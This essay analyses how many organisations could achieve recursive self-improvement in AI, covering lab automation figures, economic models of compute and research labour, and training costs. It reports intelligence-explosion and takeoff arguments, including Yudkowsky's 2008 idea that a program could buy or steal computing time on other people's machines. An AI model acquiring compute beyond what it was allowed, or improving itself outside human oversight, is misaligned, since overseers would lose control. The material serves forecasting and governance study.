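# How many organisations could build self-improving AI, and how the cost of compute limits who can try

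## What is recursive self-improvement, and what does counting those able to reach it mean?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of that research. For most of the history of AI, people did all of this work. By late 2026 leading AI companies had handed a good part of it to their own models, and one of them, OpenAI, had set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher.

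The number of organisations that could carry the process through to the end affects how it can be governed. If only two or three can, a handful of executives and governments will make most of the decisions and inspectors will know where to go, but if two hundred can, an agreement among the largest companies will have little effect. The number is hard to estimate, partly because outsiders lack full figures for the companies' costs and chips, and partly because people use both "recursive self-improvement" and "able to reach it" in several senses.

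### The loop, step by step

A company starts with a model it has already trained and sets it up as an agent, which can write a program, run it, read the result and try again without a person approving each step. Much of the work is ordinary engineering. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes one case in which a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to a single debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

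Anthropic repeats one experiment with every new model. It gives the model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing all the original checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These results are a reasonable way to compare models on this one task, but the speed-up depends heavily on how slow the starting code was, so they don't mean that Anthropic can train its products 52 times faster.

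Agents can also propose the experiments. Anthropic had a group of them work on an unsolved question in AI safety, whether people can rely on a weak model to supervise a strong one. The goal was to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of production size.

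Changes that survive testing go into the next full training run. The loop is complete when the new model takes over the old one's jobs, along with some that people had still been doing. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI lists many steps in this process: designing an improvement, writing tests for it, building the infrastructure, catching bugs and merging the winning idea into a core training run. It notes that a failure at any step can hold up all the others.

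People still make most of the choices about what to do next in research. Anthropic's staff collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a colleague had made a poor choice, showed models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the person's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. In another 127 moments, when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

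### Where the idea comes from

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, set out the argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would also design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Toner, Beers and colleagues, *When AI Builds AI*, 2026).

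According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, later popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" in works of 2001 and 2008, and plausibly coined it. He meant a program that could rewrite its own code, and in 2008 he debated with the economist Robin Hanson whether a single project could overtake the rest of the world this way.

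AI companies now work differently. A current model helps to build a successor rather than editing itself into something better overnight, and somebody must then train that successor on a great deal of data and a great many chips. Good's argument left out the cost of this training, which matters when counting the organisations that could do it.

### Assistance, automation and acceleration

In its weakest sense, recursive self-improvement covers any help that AI gives to AI researchers. In their report on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in July 2025, Toner and colleagues count any use of AI that speeds up AI research as a degree of automation. By that standard, the process is years old. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that people have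 long used one generation of models to write code for the next.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sets a much higher bar. Its *Technical primer*, from November 2026, uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean full automation, with no human intervention needed. Anthropic similarly uses the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor. Some writers use it to describe a change of pace rather than a degree of automation, in which progress feeds on itself and keeps getting faster.

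Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, found the term so inconsistent that they built their analysis on narrower ones.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Feedback loop | What a system puts out today goes back into it as an input tomorrow. Arguably most technologies have such loops. |
| R&D automatability | AI can make technical improvements on its own that at least match those of human researchers, at equal cost. People may still hold research jobs. |
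| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI systems suffice to speed up AI progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. |
| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. |

Progress could slow down even if AI did all the research, because each improvement might be much harder to find than the last. Acceleration also does not require full automation, because under the definition the number of human researchers only has to stop growing, not fall to zero.

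A small model from the same paper makes the condition exact. It rests on algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. Hold staff and chips fixed, and suppose that efficiency rises by 1%. Let *s* be the percentage change in the rate of new discoveries that follows directly, because past discoveries make later ones easier or harder to find. Let *c* be the percentage by which the models' capability rises, and *r* the percentage by which discovery speeds up for each 1% of added capability. Progress accelerates by itself when

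*s* + *r* × *c* > 1.

With the invented values *s* = 0.3, *c* = 0.5 and *r* = 1, the sum is 0.8, so the growth rate of efficiency gradually falls even though AI is helping. If better models raise *r* to 1.6 and nothing else changes, the sum becomes 1.1 and growth speeds up with each round, even with people still involved.

Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough calibration with real data, using a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. They found that acceleration would sustain itself if each added point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The gain per point has been around 9% since coding agents arrived, and it has been rising.

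For counting organisations, it makes sense to reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for a loop in which AI systems do the research themselves, and to treat self-sustaining acceleration as a further stage that the loop might not reach. If merely using AI to assist research were enough, any firm with a subscription to a coding agent would count.

### What the loop consumes

AI research uses people's time, data and three kinds of computing. People choose problems and judge results, like the staff who picked the supervision problem and wrote its scoring rules. Two of the kinds of computing are training compute and experimental compute. Training compute is used for a model's final training run, such as the one that produced OpenAI's Astra. Experimental compute is used to test ideas before and between those runs. For example, a team might train ten small models with ten variants of a method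 to see which learns fastest. Experiments can use far more compute than final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model, including one that works as a researcher. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of it a day at the prices the company charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Data is whatever a model learns from, including training environments, which are automatically scored tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. An employee of a leading company told the Georgetown workshop they had generated around a thousand environments with internal AI tools, far more than one person could have written.

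Any of these can become the bottleneck. At Anthropic, for example, agents already produce code faster than staff can review it. Compute for experiments is a more worrying potential bottleneck. If researchers and chips for experiments are each of little use without the other, a company that adds a million artificial researchers to a fixed stock of chips will leave most of them waiting to run experiments. Anthropic expects that once AI systems develop their own successors, the pace of progress will depend entirely on the supply of compute and how quickly those systems find efficiencies. Copying software costs far less than building data centres, so the number of organisations able to do this depends heavily on money and hardware.

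### How much of the research AI did in late 2026

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of research. In September the company published a better one, the share of its AI research and development that AI performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August and none in February, meaning that it completed most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). Claude was at least a collaborator on about 90% of the work, where a collaborator does large pieces under close direction.

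OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By then, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

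These figures measure activity, which can grow much faster than progress, as OpenAI warns about its own figures. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR looked at progress directly and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had achieved recursive self-improvement, so the count is of organisations that might be able to reach it.

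### Four different counts

"How many organisations could reach it?" has at least four readings, and evidence that settles one of them may be useless for the others.

The count can mean the number of *contributors*, the organisations that must take part for a single self-improvement loop to run. The answer is one if a company has everything it needs in-house, and more if it depends on a chip supplier, a seller of data or the published ideas of its rivals. This measures the size of the smallest working group, but not how many such groups exist.

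The count can cover the *starters*, the organisations able to begin an attempt. This is a low bar. The Japanese research organisation Sakana AI, which is far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic, has launched a group called RSI Lab, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from June 2026.

The *sustainers* can keep going through generation after generation of models, paying for the experiments and the training run each time. There will be fewer of them than starters, and early success is a poor predictor of who they will be. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of the work that are easy to check and then can improve them no further. For example, if the low-level code that drives the chips already runs at half its maximum efficiency, that efficiency can at most double. A starter might make dramatic gains this way for several months and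 get no further. A company that can sell its improved models can also keep going by spending the revenue on more chips, though this feedback loop is slower.

The last group is the *arrivals*, the organisations that reach recursive self-improvement before the first success changes the situation for everybody else. The leader might pull too far ahead, buy up the available chips, or frighten a government into stopping the others.

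An invented case shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose that self-improvement takes hold after three rounds of research, which cost $10 million, $300 million and $5 billion. Thirty organisations can pay for the first round, but only five can pay for all three, and those five buy all their chips from the same supplier. Three of them are on course to finish by May and the other two during the following year. In June the first company to finish buys the supplier's entire output for two years, so the last two never finish. This world has thirty starters, five sustainers, three arrivals and two contributors to each loop, a developer and the chip supplier.

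The counts can also change independently. If the price of the first round fell to $1 million, there might be three hundred starters, with no change in anything else. If the leader bought the chips in February instead of June, the number of arrivals would drop from three to one, even though nobody's budget or talent had changed. The number of contributors instead determines whether the other counts refer to single organisations or alliances. If no organisation can run the loop alone, the sustainers and arrivals are alliances, and each company that hopes to be among them first has to find partners.

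## Can one organisation do it alone, with the chips it already has?

In their 2008 debate on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about whether the growth from self-improving AI would take place in one team's computers or across a whole economy of firms that trade with each other. They largely agreed on how large a change it might bring. In *Economics of the Singularity*, published the same year, Hanson estimated that a world economy that doubled about every fifteen years could come to double in between a week and a month.

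### The 2008 debate

In essays such as *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that an AI could redesign the part of itself that does the designing, whereas people had accumulated science for centuries without using it to redesign their brains. The gains might be large, since human brains differ rather little from chimpanzee brains but human achievements are far greater. He also argued that if each improvement helps to find the next, progress should either stall or keep accelerating, and only a finely tuned law of diminishing returns would hold it to a moderate pace. He thought the scarce input was insight into how minds work, which a few people can have and keep to themselves. Computers were easier to get, because a clever enough program could buy or steal time on other people's, so a small team with the right insight would need very little from anyone else.

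Hanson thought this view greatly overrated insight. He argued that most innovation consists of many small improvements to particular tools and practices, and that grand general ideas account for little of the total. A capable mind would probably be similar, with most of its ability coming from a huge amount of specific knowledge. No organisation produces all of that knowledge itself. A firm that trades benefits from improvements made elsewhere, which an isolated firm would have to reproduce. Hanson also looked at the two earlier jumps in the rate of economic growth, farming and industry. Each began in a particular place, but the methods spread, and no single village or town ended up owning the result.

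In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, argued against the idea that a small team could get far ahead. He expected that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at improving AI, somebody will build one that is mediocre at it. The mediocre system will still be useful, so many organisations will be using it or something like it. By the time the superb system arrives, the rest of the world will already have sped up, and the runner-up will not be far behind. Christiano also disputed the chimpanzee comparison. Evolution was not selecting apes for their ability to do science, so a sudden jump in that ability is a poor guide to what happens when developers select for it at every step.

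Events up to late 2026 look more like Christiano's account than Yudkowsky's. Anthropic and OpenAI had each handed part of their research to AI, and neither had pulled far ahead of the other. However, the objection works best against the idea of a surprise from an obscure team, and is weaker against that of a large company with a few months' lead, if the company's self-improvement loop can sustain itself from then on.

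### What the loop has to buy from others

Whether one company can sustain the self-improvement loop alone depends on which inputs the loop needs. If it needs only better software, the company could stop trading with everyone else and keep accelerating on the chips it already had. If the loop also needs more chips, fresh data or customers' money, then chip makers, data suppliers and customers are part of it, and it depends on the wider economy, as Hanson argues.

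In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops: AI can improve AI software, design better chips and, with robots, help build more chips. A company like Anthropic can run the software loop in-house. The two hardware loops involve chip designers, factories and the factories' suppliers.

Cunningham and colleagues add financial feedback loops, in which sales of better models pay for more computing and data. "Output" in their model can be a country's GDP or one firm's revenue, and they consider the loop self-evidently under way at the level of the firm. One growing firm can buy many more chips without raising their price much, which is harder for a whole economy.

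Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration extends the one for software alone. As before, *s* is the direct effect of past discoveries on the rate of new ones, *c* the gain in capability from 1% more algorithmic efficiency, and *r* the gain in the speed of discovery from 1% more capability. Let *y* be the percentage by which revenue rises for each 1% of added capability. Let *t* and *d* be the percentages by which capability rises with 1% more training compute and 1% more data. Let *e* and *k* be the percentages by which discovery speeds up with 1% more experimental compute and 1% more inference compute. Progress accelerates by itself when

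*rc*/(1 − *s*) + *y*(*t* + *d*) + *yc*(*e* + *k*)/(1 − *s*) > 1.

The first term is the software loop on its own. The second comes from spending revenue on larger training runs and more data, and the third from spending it on research. With the invented values used earlier, *s* = 0.3, *c* = 0.5 and *r* = 1, the first term is 0.71, so the software loop fizzles. If we add *y* = 0.4, *t* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.1, and let *e* and *k* sum to 0.5, the other two terms are 0.24 and 0.14, and the total is 1.10. At these values, progress that would die out if the company worked in secret accelerates once it can spend its earnings.

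The formula assumes that chips and data accumulate in step with revenue, which is optimistic because data centres take a long time to build. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment pays for most of what the leading companies spend. The money therefore often arrives before the revenue, and the loop depends partly on what investors expect the next model to earn.

The leading companies were not acting alone in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI had committed about $50 billion to computing for the year, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and that Anthropic was securing more computing to meet fast-growing demand for its models. Some of Anthropic's capacity came from SpaceX, which trains frontier models of its own. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter,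 compared with $433 million in all of 2023. None of this shows whether a company could manage without its suppliers. Answering that requires holding the number of chips fixed and estimating how far extra thinking can make up for not having more.

### How far can researchers stand in for chips?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, modelled this case and then tried to measure it. In their model the quality of a company's algorithms, *A*, improves at the rate

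*θ* × *A*^*φ* × *F*(*K*, *L*)^*λ*.

Here *K* is the computing available for research and *L* is cognitive labour from people or AI systems. The function *F* combines the two into research effort. The constant *θ* sets the scale, and *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. The exponent *φ* is the same quantity as *s* above. Each proportional improvement makes the next one easier to find if *φ* exceeds 1 and harder to find if *φ* is below 1.

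Everything turns on the shape of *F*, for which they use a standard form from economics:

*F* = (*γK*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*)*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

The weight *γ* is the importance of compute relative to labour, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between them. When *σ* is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. When it is below 1, the chips limit research effort, however many researchers there are. When it is exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1 − *γ*), which has no such limit, but a 1% increase in labour raises research effort by only about (1 − *γ*)%.

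Whitfill and Wu then suppose that someone invents an AI that can do everything a human researcher does. The company's chips stay the same, but better algorithms let it run more copies of the AI, so *L* grows with *A* while *K* does not. Whether growth becomes explosive depends on the elasticity. The last column of this table shows the conditions worked out with invented values, *φ* = 0.4, *λ* = 0.8 and *γ* = 0.5.

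| Elasticity *σ* | Condition for explosive growth | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | *φ* > 1 | 0.4, so no |
| Exactly 1 | *φ* + (1 − *γ*)*λ* > 1 | 0.8, so no |
| Above 1 | *φ* + *λ* > 1 | 1.2, so yes |

If the elasticity is below 1, the condition for an explosion is very demanding. Research effort stops growing once it reaches the ceiling, so any further acceleration has to come from discoveries making later discoveries easier. If that effect were strong enough, a constant number of human researchers would have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, and the history of most industries is consistent with their view.

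### Two estimates that clash

To estimate *σ*, they assembled 27 firm-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 11 of them from DeepMind. They looked at how the amount of computing a company uses per employee changes as wages rise or fall relative to the price of computing. They took the price of computing from chip rental rates, and wages from financial statements where these existed and otherwise from job advertisements, visa records and salary websites.

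The first estimate is 2.58, which would mean that researchers and chips substitute easily for each other. The second is −0.10. Negative values are impossible under the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The two estimates come from the same data but differ in what Whitfill and Wu count as the second input. It is compute of any sort for the estimate of 2.58, and the number of near-frontier experiments for the estimate of −0.10. They calculate that number by dividing research compute by the compute of a full-scale training run, then multiplying by a factor for how well small tests predict large ones. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over the decade, and the companies shifted their spending towards it, as one would expect if compute could do some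 of the researchers' work. But training runs grew so fast that an experiment at close to full size became more expensive relative to a researcher. The companies spent a growing share of their money on these experiments too, which suggests they had no good alternative.

To illustrate the gap, suppose compute and labour have equal weight and start at one unit each. Compute then stays fixed while labour grows.

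| Elasticity *σ* | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times | none |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | none |
| 0.89 | 2.9 times | 16 times | about 325 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | just under 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change | no change |

At 2.58, a company that has automated its researchers can stop buying chips and still make a lot of progress. At 0.5, it gets nearly all the possible benefit from the first tenfold increase in research labour, and a further hundredfold increase adds very little.

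The table includes a row for 0.89 because Whitfill and Wu got that estimate for the first version of the model when they changed how they calculated the price of computing. They describe their alternative estimates as qualitatively similar to the main ones, and most are, including 2.30 for DeepMind alone and 1.49 for the years from 2020. But 0.89 is below 1, where their theory all but rules out a software explosion. In practice the difference is smaller than it sounds, because a ceiling of 325 times the present research effort would leave room for years of major change before anyone reached it.

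The figures for research compute are the weakest part of the data. A press report indicated that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. This conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate that nine-tenths of OpenAI's research computing that year went to experiments. The two sources may partly differ in what they count, since Epoch AI includes the trial runs that prepare for a big training run as experiments. Even so, Epoch AI's estimate implies a ratio of nine to one, which is 27 times the one-to-three ratio that Whitfill and Wu used.

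This kind of error matters if the ratio of research compute to training compute changed over time. If the ratio had always been nine to one at every company, the regression's constant term would absorb the difference and both estimates of *σ* would stay the same. But suppose experiments used about as much computing as final runs in 2016 and nine times as much by 2024. Then computing per employee rose more steeply than it does in the data while computing was getting cheaper, and the true figure in the first version would be even higher than 2.58.

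The second version has a more basic problem. It estimates how researchers trade off against experiments, but the number of near-frontier experiments is the same in every row of the data because research compute is always a third of training compute. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, so the very close fit is weak evidence that the estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu say this estimate "could be badly wrong", and Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, call the findings inconclusive.

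I put little weight on either number, but the exercise is useful because it isolates the disputed question of whether experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve.

### Slowed, or stopped?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) makes the best-known case that one organisation could build self-improving AI with the chips it already has. It starts with a toy model in which one AI researcher, running on a fixed set of chips, writes one paper a month. The ideas in the first two papers double the software's efficiency, and each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the waits are two months, then three, then four and a half, and progress slows. If the next doublings take only three papers and four and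 a half, the waits shrink from two months to one and a half and then to just over one. If the waits kept shrinking at this rate, even an unlimited number of doublings would take only eight months in total.

Ideas get harder to find as research continues, but progress can still accelerate if the workforce grows fast enough to make up for it. Eth and Davidson measure this by how many times software doubles in efficiency or capability each time cumulative research effort doubles. A figure above 1 means progress accelerates. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. After allowing for gains that such estimates miss, Eth and Davidson put the figure for AI software as a whole at roughly 1 to 4.

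All of that evidence comes from years in which computing power was growing fast, and they accept that this growth may explain much of the progress. For a company with fixed chips, they cut the range of returns to about 0.5 to 2. The cut is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it matters a great deal because the new range includes the threshold. At 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and at 2 it takes about 70% as long. Even if each doubling took longer than the last, progress could be quick at first. With a return of 0.7 and a first doubling in one month, software would improve about thirtyfold in less than a year.

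Their reasons for expecting a slowdown rather than a halt are mostly things a company could do with a large supply of cheap, patient researchers. It could catch bugs before an experiment runs, stop a failing experiment early, and work on prompts and scaffolds, which need little computing. It could also learn from smaller tests, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Training a new model can also take months, but a company can use part of each efficiency gain to finish sooner. If efficiency improves thirtyfold, for example, it can make the run a third as long and still use ten times as much effective compute.

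Sceptics replied with evidence from the rest of the economy. One study of American manufacturing put the elasticity between labour and capital at about 0.7. If the two are weighted equally, that would cap AI progress at around six times its present speed, even with unlimited researchers. Davidson answered in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such studies typically observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, whereas here it would change by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. And AI researchers can run an experiment at a thousandth of the size, an option with no equivalent in, for example, a washing-machine factory.

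Davidson's strongest point is that research needs compute only as a means of running experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. In Whitfill and Wu's notation, *A* then multiplies research compute as well as labour. Research effort grows in step with both inputs, so the condition becomes *φ* + *λ* > 1, the easier one to meet, whatever the elasticity *σ*.

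This answer fails if the experiments that matter are near-frontier ones. Better algorithms reduce the compute an experiment needs, but if the company uses the same gains to train a more capable model, an experiment close to that model's size still takes the same share of its chips, so the company can't run any more of them. Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving over the previous ten years even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run had fallen, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of computing. That is a good argument against an elasticity of zero, but it doesn't show how much faster algorithms would have improved with more large experiments. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find.

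The two sides disagree about the history. In Davidson's account, near-frontier experiments became scarcer over the decade, while Whitfill and Wu, lacking data, assume their number stayed constant. The companies could settle this from their own records. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could go further and give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing or, more cheaply, ask managers whether they would get more done with twice the researchers or twice the chips. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also think the existing data are too unreliable to decide the matter.

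Davidson estimated a 10–40% chance that effective training compute would grow at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden set a much lower bar and estimated about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. Two METR authors wrote, in a note on their joint paper, that the evidence for any particular bottleneck was not overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

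Experiments may not be the only difficulty. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) leaves them out and still finds that the outcome could go either way. When AI learns to do more research tasks, a company with fixed chips has to spread them over more work. It can run more AI researchers only if each one needs less compute. Capability and efficiency must therefore both improve fast enough, which requires the return on each to exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulated draws, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The result does suggest that even with plentiful experiments, the compute needed to run the researchers could hold back a closed loop.

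### What better judgement is worth in chips

The studies so far infer substitution from company accounts or the history of algorithms. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) instead measured how much experimental compute a good researcher saves. They wrote eight research problems, such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. For each one, a human or AI "researcher" proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran all the code so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt had one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours of computing, within 120 hours of elapsed time.

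Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would typically need about ten hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 23. An attempt by the model cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert's, counting salaries and computing.

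This is direct evidence that thinking can replace some experiments. TasteVal measures the effect of better researchers, whereas the elasticity describes what happens when a company adds more of them. Better researchers get more out of each hour on a chip, as if the company had bought extra chips, so they help even when the elasticity is zero. If research effort depends entirely on compute, a million more researchers of the old quality add nothing, but researchers who need less than half the compute for the same result more than double that effort.

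A one-off gain of 2.3 times would soon run out, so the trend in efficiency matters more than its current level. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the models' efficiency with experimental compute had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the final results, regardless of the compute used, showed no such acceleration. It doubled every 14.6 months, so the models were reaching an expert's answer much sooner but were slow to improve on it.

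If the AI researchers' savings come from choosing well among known techniques, they may shrink as those techniques run out. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI researchers' official submissions by originality. Most tuned a known recipe or combined published methods, some altered a method, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either. Real research often has no known scoring rule, and when Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the rule on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant.

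One part of the study comes close to the trade-off a company with fixed chips would face. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep thinking while it waited for experiment results. It became about 1.38 times as efficient with experimental compute, while total cost rose by 53%. The interval for the efficiency gain, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no improvement. Extra thinking by the same model probably helps, but on this evidence it helps less than using a better model.

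The largest gap in this evidence is scale, because every experiment in TasteVal fitted on one chip. A multiplier of two there means finishing in half the time, not with half as many chips. If small tests predict large models well, this kind of skill could help a closed loop make a lot of progress. But if the important ideas show a benefit only in near-frontier runs, we can infer little about them from the result. Jaffe and Sherburn's own extrapolation to self-sustaining acceleration depends on the savings carrying over to frontier research and on AI directing all the experiments.

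Even the optimistic argument that one organisation could do it alone applies only to a very large one. Eth and Davidson's loop starts with a company that has fully automated its research and owns or rents the chips on which it trained the system. They estimated in 2025 that the computing needed to train a frontier model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that the number would reach many millions within a few years. The research done by these copies is supposed to make up for the lack of additional chips. A small team with a brilliant idea and a few rented machines could not run nearly as many copies, and nothing in these estimates suggests that it could succeed without them. A company that had automated its research might be able to continue without outside help, but it would first have to obtain from outside suppliers as much computing as a frontier developer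 has.

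## What does an attempt cost, and who can pay for it?

A company with as much computing as a frontier developer must keep paying for it. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on computing and infrastructure at a rate of close to $40 billion a year. Josh You of Epoch AI found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending was quadrupling annually while OpenAI's was tripling. Only part of this money goes to research, and only a small part of the research spending goes to the training run behind a new model, which is the cost people usually quote.

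### The price of a final training run

Developers seldom publish what a run costs, so outsiders work it out from the amount of arithmetic involved. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the formula

cost = *FLOP* / (*peak speed* × *utilisation* × 3,600) × *price per chip-hour*.

The chips in Denain and Wu's calculation have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed they reach in practice. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, starts at 10^25 FLOP. A run of that size needs about 11 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation, which costs about $22 million at $2 per chip-hour. The cost falls to $12 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 per chip-hour, and rises to $56 million at 15% and $3. Even someone who knows the exact FLOP could therefore be wrong about the cost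 by a factor of two or more.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, was much more expensive. Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips than about the number of calculations. It estimated that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At $2 per chip per hour, 65,000 chips running for 120 days would cost about $370 million. Using all the lowest assumptions gives $130 million, and using all the highest gives $1.2 billion.

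The price of a training run can also fall while the cost of developing a model rises. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, probably because it was in a hurry and had not yet worked out how to use more compute well in the later stages of training. Meanwhile, its spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The cost of the final run alone would therefore give the misleading impression that the barrier to entry had fallen.

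### Where the rest of the research computing goes

The $5 billion estimate for 2024 comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models for customers, and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion for 2024. It then added the $3 billion for training because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research. The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections.

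Epoch AI then estimated that the final runs of the models OpenAI released had cost only about $500 million. Much of the spending that OpenAI called "training" must have gone on other things, such as trial runs, synthetic data or unreleased models. Epoch AI counts only the released models' final runs as training, which helps explain why its ratio of research compute to training compute is so much higher than Whitfill and Wu's.

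Data from one company in one year is weak evidence. More became available in January 2026, when two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on research computing. Denain and Wu compared these figures with estimates for the models each company released.

| Company | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
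|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax's share is the least certain because it depends heavily on a family of video models whose training cost Denain and Wu could estimate only roughly. Excluding those models' training lowers the share to about 12%, which is too low because the total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai disclosed only what it paid outside suppliers, so its total research spending was probably larger and the share for final runs smaller. Chips also sit idle more often during experiments, because of failed jobs and debugging, so experiments account for a smaller share of the FLOP than of the spending. These caveats don't change the main finding that final runs took well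 under half the research computing budget at companies whose budgets differed by a factor of 35.

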